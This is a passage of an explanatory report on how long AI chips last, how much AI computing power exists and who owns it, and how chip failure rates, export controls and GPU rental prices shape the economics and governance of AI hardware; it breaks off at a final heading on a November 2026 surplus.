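# Hardware obsolescence, compute stockpiles and the governance of AI

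## AI chips, data centres and the controls placed on them

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors designed for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. Technology companies buy them by the hundred thousand, and chip designers release better ones every year or two. Most older chips keep working, and their owners can run them, sell them or switch them off. These choices affect how much computing power the world has and where it is located. They also matter for policy because governments have begun to regulate AI through its hardware. The United States, for example, has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

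### What an accelerator does

An ordinary computer processor works through a few streams of instructions at a time and can handle almost any task. An accelerator gives up much of that flexibility to do thousands of multiplications and additions at once. This suits AI because a trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and using the model means repeatedly multiplying them by other numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use in video games), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it numbers.

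Developers first use accelerators for training. The chips run examples, mostly text, through the model, measure the error in its predictions, calculate how each parameter should change to reduce that error, and update the parameters. They repeat this process for weeks or months. Each chip handles part of the model or some of the examples, and the chips must exchange results at every step before continuing, so one slow chip or faulty cable can delay thousands of others. Developers therefore train their largest models on large blocks of identical, recent chips connected by very fast links.

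Inference is the running of a finished model. A user sends a question, and the model, with its parameters fixed, produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time. A single server, or a rack of them for the biggest models, can hold a whole copy of the model, and each user's request is independent of the others. Inference therefore spreads easily over many sites and over chips of different ages, and a chip too old for a frontier training run can still run inference. The distinction between training and inference has blurred somewhat, because some newer training methods use inference to produce huge numbers of trial answers and then train the model on the good ones.

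Chips reach a data centre already built into servers or racks. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from a policy institute, traces the steps from packaged chip to accelerator board to server to rack. H100s, the Nvidia chips that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024, often come eight to a server. Their successors, the Blackwell generation, mostly come in racks of 72. Epoch AI gathered analysts' estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million per rack.

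AI data centres need a great deal of electricity. A recent chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the combined rating of its chips. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, built by the developer xAI in Memphis. Its hardware was worth an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The hardware cost and power needs of the leading systems had each been roughly doubling every year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

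The building is also a large expense. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and a 200-megawatt campus $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of the smaller campus's cost is for IT equipment, and one-third is for the real estate and its power infrastructure, which age more slowly than the chips.

### How much computing power there is, and who owns it

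The usual unit of AI computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100. A simple count of chips would mislead, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. To convert a chip, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and the A100, the H100's predecessor, at about 0.3.

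Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take weeks or months to install, so only about 12 to 16 million were running, depending on the assumed delay. The total has kept growing. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Applying that growth to the roughly 12 million sold by mid-2025 gives about 31 million.

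The amount of new capacity that designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the capacity that all designers had sold by the end of 2025.

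H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance, but inference also depends on how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips. Li used an index that includes both and found that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times over the same year. H100-equivalents understate how far new chips are ahead of old ones at this work.

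These totals do not subtract the chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI argues that this omission has only a small effect because sales are growing so fast, and the arithmetic supports this. If yearly sales have long grown by a factor of *g* each year, chips more than *n* years old make up 1/*g*ⁿ of everything ever sold. At *g* = 2.5, chips over four years old are less than 3% of the total, so scrapping all of them would barely change it. The omission would matter much more if growth slowed. At a steady *g* of 1.2, chips over four years old would be nearly half of all sales, and the size of the world's compute stock (all the AI chips that exist and can still run) would depend heavily on how long owners keep them.

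Most of the world's stock of AI chips belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Hyperscalers use some of this capacity for their own models, search engines and advertising, and all except Meta rent some out.

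Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, which they often buy with borrowed money. A prominent example is CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI and Meta. Ownership can be complicated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors may hold part of a data centre through a joint venture, and that a company may use a cluster it owns outright as collateral for its debts.

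The developers of the best-known models mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably to more than a million, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's running capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the exception and owned most of its chips. By May 2026, however, it had agreed to rent its entire first Colossus site to Anthropic, little more than a year after Colossus had been the world's leading site.

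Governments own some chips too, chiefly in national laboratories and publicly funded computing centres, but they matter more because they control which chips cross their borders. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies owned a little over 5% at the end of 2025, but this figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would add about three percentage points.

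### Four lives of one chip

People who argue about how long AI chips last are often talking about different things. For example, when a cloud company bought an Nvidia A100 for about $12,000 in the autumn of 2022, Nvidia had been shipping the design since June 2020 and its replacement, the H100, was just arriving.

*Frontier life* is the time from a chip design's release to its last use in training one of the largest models. It is a property of the design and doesn't depend on an individual chip's age. According to Epoch AI, the median for leading designs since 2017 is 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. These figures slightly overstate the time the chips spent in use because Epoch AI counts up to the publication of the last such model. If the A100's frontier life matched the median, it ended in the spring of 2024, when the chip in the example was about a year and a half old.

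*Book life* is the number of years over which the owner's accounts spread a chip's cost. Managers choose it, within accounting rules. With a book life of six years, the company records an expense of $2,000 a year for the A100 until autumn 2028, while with four years it records $3,000 a year for the same chip until autumn 2026.

*Physical life* is the time until the chip fails beyond repair. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years, which would put the end of physical life between 2025 and 2028. This assumption does not distinguish chips that broke from chips that were switched off, and the true figure is disputed.

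*Economic life*, the time during which running the chip earns more than the best alternative use of its power and space, is the hardest to put a date on. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. In a full building with no spare electricity, every A100 therefore uses power with which a B200 could do about three times as much computation. In a half-empty building, an A100 is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Higher rents can also extend a chip's economic life. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, which has probably kept some old chips running that their owners would otherwise have unplugged.

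An A100 may have dropped out of frontier training in 2024 but remain in its owner's accounts until 2028. It may stop being worth running before or after either date, depending on which other chips the owner could run in its place.

### Why governments act on hardware

Chips are easier to regulate than trained models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them. They are also expensive. Figures given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, work out at about $25,000 for each Hopper chip (the H100 and its close relative the H200), and a training system needs tens of thousands of chips. Production is concentrated in a few firms. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines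 that print the finest circuits. Buyers are concentrated too. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

Counts of AI computing power are inexact. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so an official relying on that estimate could be wrong by a factor of five.

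Compute controls, the rules that govern AI through its hardware, take several forms. Export licences require sellers to get permission before shipping powerful chips to certain countries. Controls further up the supply chain cover the machines, memory and other components a country would need to make its own chips. Limits on rented access apply to customers who use chips remotely in someone else's data centre without importing them. A chip register records who holds each chip and where. On-chip mechanisms, built into the hardware or its software, could for example report a chip's location or stop it running without a valid licence. Compute thresholds impose duties on the developer of any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation.

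US export bans have stopped further sales of certain AI chips to China but have not removed the installed base, the chips already in use there. After the first rules of October 2022, Nvidia sold China two chips that kept within the limits, the A800 and the H800. The US government banned both in October 2023, by which time Nvidia had sold well over 200,000 of them, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia then introduced a much weaker chip, the H20, and sold nearly a million of those in 2024, before new restrictions covered it in April 2025.

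The effect of a ban on chip sales depends on how long chips stay useful. If they last only three or four years, the ban has more effect each year as the chips already bought become less useful. If they last eight, a country or company can rely on its existing chips for a long time. Older chips would also accumulate, and someone could switch them all at once to running the most capable AI, a situation known as a compute overhang.

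## How long AI chips keep working

An AI chip can go out of service because it breaks, because cloud companies and software makers stop supporting it, or because developers stop using its design for their largest training runs. These events tend to happen at very different ages. In the best records, operators replaced fewer than 1% of chips each year because of faults. Cloud companies and software makers have usually ended support after seven to ten years, and developers have usually stopped using a design for their largest training runs after about four years.

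### How often chips fail

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips, about 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of these to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. These 220 interruptions amount to 1.34 per 100 chips over 54 days, or about 9 per 100 over a year. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, Shilov treats this as an annual failure rate and multiplies it by three to get 27% over three years.

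However, Meta counted interruptions to a job, and most interruptions don't destroy a chip. Because the GPUs train in step, a fault in one of them stops the other 16,383. Engineers then restart the job from its last saved state, and the faulty GPU often needs only a reset. For example, the memory can correct a single wrong bit, but two wrong bits in the same place will usually crash the job. The H100 then replaces the faulty row of memory with one of 512 spare rows. In November 2024 an error of this kind ended a job on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and the server was accepting jobs again about 19 hours later.

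A single bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced 37 of its interruptions to seven servers. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, of which memory faults caused 23% and faulty GPU computation 7%. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, the calculation that gave 9% for Llama 3 gives about 3% here, or 5% with all the faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, some of which were GPU faults. Meta's engineers credit the improvement in GPU computation to fixes for particular faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

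Interruptions are still a serious problem for training, because the chance that some chip will fail rises with the number of chips. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a job on 100,000 GPUs. But this failure rate is a poor guide to how many chips will still work in five years. Estimating that requires counts of replacements.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) makes the same objection to the 9% figure and points to replacement data from Delta. The data come from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Delta's staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start up and two H100s with memory errors that the spare rows could not fix. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors over the 895 days, about 3,700 for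 each chip replaced.

These rates are based on only six replacements. Only two were H100s, so the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. The paper also leaves out chips that staff replaced while testing Delta before it opened to users, when errors were about ten times as frequent. Engineers expect many faults at first, then a long quiet period, then more faults as parts wear out, a pattern they call the bathtub curve. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend during Delta's operation, but 895 days may be too short for wear to appear. Delta's GPUs also ran under fairly mild conditions. They were liquid-cooled, averaged about 40°C, and were busy only 51% of the time (A100s) or 41% (H100s).

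Zeoli's other main source is Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with more than 27,000 V100s, the generation before the A100. Zeoli writes that only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error in five and a half years. The original study, *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024), gives the same percentage (112 of 27,756 GPUs), but its logs cover less than two and a half years, from January 2020 to May 2022. It also counts double-bit errors, not replacements. Of the 33 GPUs that had the error more than once, Oak Ridge took 11 out of service. A GPU that failed in some other way would not appear in these numbers, so the numbers are weaker evidence of durability than Zeoli suggests.

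| Record | Chips | Events | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 16,384 H100s | 220 interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 9 |
| Later Meta training | about 32,000 GPUs | 205 interruptions from GPU or memory faults | about 3 |
| Delta | 448 A100s | 4 replacements | 0.36 |
| Delta | 608 H100s | 2 replacements | 0.82 |
| Summit | 27,756 V100s | 112 GPUs with a double-bit memory error | 0.17 |

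Summit's full history is better evidence. Oak Ridge planned to shut it down at the end of 2023 but kept it running for another year because it was so useful to scientists. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2024), the extension required a new storage system because the old one was failing. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that Summit would retire in November 2024 after almost six years of service.

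AI training may be harder on chips than the scientific work that Summit and Delta mostly did. Oles and colleagues found that double-bit errors were more common after large swings in a GPU's power use and in GPUs that had been used more heavily over their lives. High temperature mattered little. Llama 3's developers describe such swings, in which tens of thousands of GPUs raise or lower their power use at once as they wait for one another. Replacement rates in large AI clusters are therefore probably higher than Delta's, though it's hard to say by how much.

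However, chips can last a long time even under heavy use. Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, keeps its GPUs in intensive use for five or six years, busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then moves them to lighter work for several more years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports these figures and assumes a total life of ten years in its environmental accounts.

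The main counterexample is Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) reports that its 18,688 GPUs needed three rounds of repairs in nearly seven years, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. Survival also depended on cooling. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites the study's survival curves, in which more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled third of the machine lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% survived in the lowest positions, nearest the cold air, but only a little over 60% survived in the highest. Losing 40% in six years is about 8% a year, so failure rates close to the Llama 3 figure can occur when hardware is faulty or poorly cooled.

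If 1% of chips fail each year, 94% still work after six years, and even with a 9% annual failure rate, 57% do. Epoch AI's assumed lifespan of three to six years therefore looks too short as an estimate of how long chips can last, although it may be a reasonable estimate of when owners choose to switch them off.

Like retirements, failures have little effect on the world's compute stock while sales grow quickly. If sales have long grown by a factor of *g* a year and a fraction *f* of working chips fails each year, whatever their age, the share of all chips ever sold that has failed is λ/(λ + ln *g*), where λ = −ln(1 − *f*). At the recent growth factor of 2.5, this share is about 9% if *f* is 9%, and about 1% if *f* is 1%. If the growth factor fell to 1.2 and stayed there, the share would eventually reach 34% if *f* is 9%, and 5% if *f* is 1%.

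### The claim that chips last one to three years

Many articles say that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. The claim goes back to an autumn 2024 Twitter post by Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor. The post quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who thought a constantly busy GPU would last "three years at most". Goedecke thinks the quotation came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour for interviews with investors. If so, the architect had a reason to sound confident. In any case, the architect was offering an opinion, not reporting Google's failure records.

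Shilov's article brought the claim to a wide audience and made it stronger, saying that a GPU that is busy 60% to 70% of the time typically survives one to two years, and three at most. Shilov warned that Tom's Hardware could not verify who the architect was. Kshirsagar omits this warning in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kshirsagar writes that technical analyses "have converged" on one to three years, but the only evidence given for physical wear comes from the same architect. *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) still repeated the range in August 2026, and blamed constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance.

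The replacement data contradict this. If GPUs typically failed within two years, Delta would have lost more than half of its 448 A100s in 895 days, but it replaced only four. Delta's A100s were busy 51% of the time, somewhat less than the 60% to 70% in Shilov's article, but that difference could hardly explain such a gap. The claim also conflicts with a figure in Shilov's own article. If 27% of GPUs fail within three years, 73% are still working at an age that, according to the claim, hardly any should reach.

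Large cloud companies also report long chip lives. Goedecke notes that Google has publicly reported running eight-year-old TPUs at "100% utilization", and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. The oldest A100s were then more than five years old. These statements show that companies can still put old accelerators to use, but they don't provide a failure rate. Neither company gave the share of its chips that had failed, and Amazon could have been replacing individual GPUs inside its servers.

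Kshirsagar also argues that newer chips are so much faster that a three-year-old chip becomes uneconomic even if it works perfectly. This claim about economic life depends on rental prices and power costs, and it could be true even though the claim about physical wear is wrong.

### When cloud providers and Nvidia end support

Cloud companies rent out chips in virtual machines and eventually retire the machine types that use old chips. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, scheduled the end of its K80, P100 and P40 machines for August and September 2023, according to *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, a post on the investment blog MBI Deep Dives. Zeoli reports that Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, eight years after its launch, and that Google Cloud closed its last P100 machines on 21 September 2026.

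Nvidia announced the K80 in November 2014 and the P100 in April 2016, so the K80 was almost nine years old when Azure withdrew it, and the P100 was more than ten when Google did. Zeoli's figures, about seven years for the K80 and nine for the P100, therefore look low.

Azure's customers lost access to the P100 about three years before Google's did. The chip is very unlikely to have worn out that much sooner in Azure's data centers, so the dates mostly reflect business decisions. Zeoli writes that none of these chips was retired because it had stopped working.

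Nvidia also stops supporting older chips in its software. Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through a set of tools called CUDA, which Nvidia updates for each new generation of chips. Version 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for the Volta generation, which includes the V100, about eight years after its launch. The owner of a V100 can stay on an older version of CUDA and run everything that worked before. Over time, though, new AI models and tools tend to require newer versions, and the owner has to adapt them or do without. An owner who can't buy newer chips, for example because of export controls, has much more reason to adapt them than a cloud company with plenty of newer chips.

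### When a design leaves the largest training runs

Cloud companies and Nvidia usually support a chip design for much longer than its frontier life. Using its databases of AI models and chips, Epoch AI measured frontier life as the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if, when it came out, it was among the ten trained with the most computation.

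Epoch AI left out any chip design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still be using it. In the past, 95% of the gaps between consecutive frontier models on the same design had been shorter than seven months. This left five designs from the V100 onwards, with frontier lives of 2.3 to 4.5 years and a median of 3.9. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but developers at that time spread their work over many kinds of chip, and the older designs trained an average of only about two frontier models each.

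With only five designs, the median is the life of the third-longest-lasting one, and a single new case could shift it by months. Nine of the 88 frontier models had unknown hardware that could also affect the result. The estimate is probably a little too low because it leaves out designs still in use, and the longest-lasting designs are the most likely to be left out. When Epoch AI looked at all notable models, including smaller ones, the longest life rose to 6.5 years, so at least one design was still used to train notable models well after four years.

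The H100 will be an important addition to the sample. It reached buyers in the autumn of 2022, so a frontier life within Epoch AI's range would end between early 2025 and the spring of 2027, and a life equal to the median would have ended around September 2026. In February 2026, Salpekar and colleagues described Meta's very large training jobs on GPUs with HBM3, the H100's type of memory. This suggests that the H100's frontier life has lasted at least around three years, but it doesn't show when it ended or will end. The Blackwell chips of 2024 are too recent to show how long a frontier life lasts.

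Nvidia's release schedule helps explain the figure of about four years for how long a chip design stays in the largest training runs. The Volta generation came out in 2017 and Ampere, which includes the A100, in 2020. Since then Nvidia has released a new generation every two years, with Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, according to *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous online analysis that projects another in 2028. If this pattern holds, a design typically stays in the largest training runs until about the time its second successor appears. The second successor was Blackwell for the A100 and is Rubin for the H100.

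According to the same analysis, each generation has three to four times the performance per watt of the one before, which would make chips 9 to 16 times as efficient after two generations. That seems far too high as a general rule. The B200 is two generations newer than the A100 but does only about three times as much computation per watt.

New generations of AI chips displace old ones mostly by outnumbering them. Epoch AI estimates that Volta chips made up 96% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2019 and only 2% at the end of 2024. In the last two years of that period, the estimated computing power of the Volta chips fell by only about a quarter. Their share fell mostly because Nvidia sold so many newer chips.

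## When an old chip is still worth running

Whether an old chip is worth running depends on whether the building has power and space to spare. Even a chip that easily covers its costs may not be worth keeping if the building is full.

### With power to spare

An owner with spare power and space should keep a chip running as long as

*u* × *r* > *c*

where *r* is the hourly rent, *u* is the share of hours for which customers rent the chip, and *c* is the cash cost of keeping it on for an hour, including electricity, cooling, staff and repairs. The purchase price does not appear. The owner has already spent it, and unplugging the chip won't bring it back, apart from whatever a second-hand buyer would pay. A company that uses its own chips can apply the same rule, with *r* as the price of renting similar capacity elsewhere.

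Suppose an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run. That figure is probably not too low, because electricity makes up only a small part of it. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts, and cooling and other equipment bring the total to about 0.8 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs between six and seven cents an hour, which leaves more than 30 cents for everything else. At a rent of $1.02 an hour, the chip earns $0.62 more than it costs to run, and at $1.58 it earns $1.18 more. The owner covers the running costs if customers rent the chip 39% of the time at the lower rent or 25% of the time at the higher.

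The actual rent for an A100 was within this range, at $1.35 an hour on 17 December 2025. That figure comes from Silicon Data, which publishes indices of GPU rents, and is cited in Kshirsagar's second post on the subject, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Kshirsagar concluded that rents for the A100 and H100 had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, but gave no figure for running costs. For $1.35 to leave only a small margin, an A100 would have to cost more than a dollar an hour to run, over fifteen times its electricity bill.

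### With power as the limit

In a full building, an owner should keep the old chip only if it earns more per kilowatt than its replacement would:

(*r* − *c*) / *p* > (*R* − *C* − *K*) / *P*

Lowercase letters refer to the old chip and capitals to the new one. *p* and *P* are the kilowatts each chip takes up, and *K* is the hourly cost of buying the new chip, which is its price plus a return on the money, spread over its working years. There is no *k* because the owner has already paid for the old chip. Where rack space runs out before power, the owner can count rack positions instead of kilowatts.

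Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000. Doubling these figures to cover the rest of the site, as Epoch AI does, gives 1.4 and 2 kilowatts. *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis' spring 2026 analysis of the rental market, reports that a 50-megawatt site holds about 24,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell model. That is 2.1 kilowatts each, which suggests that the doubling is about right. Scaling up the A100's assumed running cost in proportion to power gives $0.70 an hour for the H100 and $1.00 for the B200. At the midpoint of analysts' estimates for a 72-chip rack, a Blackwell chip costs about $42,000. Paying that off over four years with a 10% return takes about $13,250 a year, or $1.51 an hour.

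Rents for both chips are available for one date in September 2026 and one in November. The September rents come from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, and were reported on a Korean technology site in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The November rents come from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). The calculation assumes that customers rent both chips all the time.

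| | 7 September 2026 | 28 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rent per hour | $3.28 | $2.95 |
| B200 rent per hour | $6.75 | $9.52 |
| H100 earnings per kilowatt-hour, after running costs | $1.84 | $1.61 |
| B200 earnings per kilowatt-hour, after running and purchase costs | $2.12 | $3.50 |

In September the B200 earned only 15% more per kilowatt than the H100, and the cost of replacing the servers could easily have cancelled that gain. By late November it earned more than twice as much, which gave owners without spare power good reason to replace their H100s. Owners with spare power had every reason to keep theirs, because the H100 still rented for about four times its running cost.

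That assumes the owner can get B200s and that the building can power and cool them. For much of 2026, owners couldn't get them quickly. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that new Blackwell orders would take until June or July to arrive, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. An owner who removes an H100 in March for a replacement that arrives in July loses four months' rent on the H100. Until the new chip is ready to install, the rule for spare power applies, even in a full building.

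### Spot, contract and advertised rents

The table shows short-term rents, but most of the money in the market is spent under contracts. SemiAnalysis divides the market by length of commitment. Rentals of under three months include on-demand capacity, which a customer can start and stop renting at will, and spot capacity, which is whatever a provider has left over. Contracts of three months to about three years serve smaller developers and other companies. Contracts of four or five years mostly go to large AI developers, which reserve 50 or 100 megawatts at a time.

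On-demand prices are a poor measure of week-to-week demand. Providers usually keep a price fixed while the share of chips in use rises and falls, and change it only when they have too many idle chips or none. Posted prices can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

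Contract length makes an even bigger difference. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared data-centre companies' disclosures about their contracts. Customers who committed for three to six months paid about $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with somewhat over $20 million for three years and $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five. Part of the gap is what short-term customers pay to avoid the risk that better chips will make these ones obsolete, a risk that customers with five-year contracts carry themselves.

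This can reverse the choice between the H100 and the B200. The five-year prices are equivalent to $1.11 to $2.13 per kilowatt-hour. Running costs are $0.50 and the purchase, now spread over five years, adds about $0.63, which leaves between nothing and $1.00. An H100 on a one-year contract at the March 2026 price of $2.35 cleared $1.18. The comparison is rough, because the contracts date from different months and don't all count megawatts in the same way. But an owner who wants the security of a five-year contract may do better to keep the H100s for now, while one who is willing to rent out new chips by the month should replace them.

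Most of the charts that investors share use data from three publishers. Silicon Data supplies daily indices, and its product page, *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, lists neocloud and hyperscaler versions for the H100 and the A100. Yahoo Finance used Silicon Data's H100 index for a widely shared chart in November 2026, and Axios used Silicon Data's data for another. Ornn's index tracks actual short-term rentals. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month and publishes the range of prices for one-year H100 contracts.

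All three also have a stake in the market they measure. Ornn runs a trading platform, SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals, and Silicon Data has a subsidiary that brokers computing power. This is a reason to check their numbers against each other, though it doesn't make them wrong. The numbers often differ. Over the three months to early December 2026, the B200's rent rose 40% by Ornn's measure, from $6.38 to $8.92, and 20% by SemiAnalysis's, from $5.52 to $6.62. Сизов (2026) reports these figures in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

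### The fall and recovery of H100 rents

During the 2023 shortage, short-term H100 rentals cost more than $8 an hour. By October 2025, the price on a one-year contract was $1.70 an hour. The shortage and the shorter rental terms explain some of the difference, but rents had clearly collapsed, and many people expected them to keep falling.

They expected this because Blackwell chips did more computation per dollar and per watt than the Hopper generation, so nobody would pay much for an H100 once Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers. In Princeton CITP's post, Kshirsagar argued that old chips could hold their value only if smaller customers took them up before the next generation arrived, and that Nvidia was releasing new chips faster than those customers could absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compared this to the used-car market after Tesla cut the price of its new cars, when used Teslas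 lost 25% to 30% of their value in a year. In buildings short of power, H100s would become "untenable at any rental price".

The power part of the argument relied on a claim that Blackwell chips were about 25 times as efficient, but by Nvidia's ratings, a B200 does only about 1.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100. The gap can be much larger for some kinds of inference, especially with very big models, but an H100 owner can rent to customers with other work. "At any rental price" was also too strong, because with the November 2026 figures above, an H100 would match a B200 per kilowatt if it rented for about $5.60.

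The larger mistake was to underestimate demand. Blackwell chips did arrive in large numbers, and Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. H100 rents rose anyway, because customers wanted still more chips. According to SemiAnalysis, the increase in demand began in late 2025 with the spread of open-weight models, which any company can download and run on rented chips. Image and video generation added to it in early 2026, as did agents, which use far more computation than chatbots.

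New supply also fell short of expectations. Memory prices rose sharply in January 2026, and contract prices for some kinds were heading for four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or cancelled new clusters. The big AI developers renewed their leases on H100s and H200s, so those chips did not return to the market. SemiAnalysis found that the H100 still offered the most performance per dollar for some training work. Half the providers it asked for 64 Hopper chips had none left.

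One-year H100 contracts passed $2 in late January and reached $2.35 in March. By 7 September, Ornn's hourly price was $3.28, up 22% in a month. 정 attributed this to companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips and took H100s instead. By late November, Silicon Data's index was about $3.11, nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Yahoo Finance chart. That was still lower than when the index began in September 2024.

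| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over $8 | peak price | Princeton CITP |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | rental index | Silicon Data, via Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | hourly rental | Ornn, via 정 |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | completed rentals | EconoTimes |
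| mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | advertised median | EconoTimes |
| late November 2026 | about $3.11 | rental index | Silicon Data, via 星島日報 |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | implied rental price | EconoTimes |

Prices rose for older chips too. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors that prices for its Ampere chips (the A100's generation) and its Hopper chips had risen 30% to 50% in a single quarter. Demand for AI may not explain all of the increase. 星島日報 also reports that the financial site ZeroHedge suggested lenders had become less willing to finance chip purchases, which pushed would-be buyers into renting.

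### The surplus of November 2026

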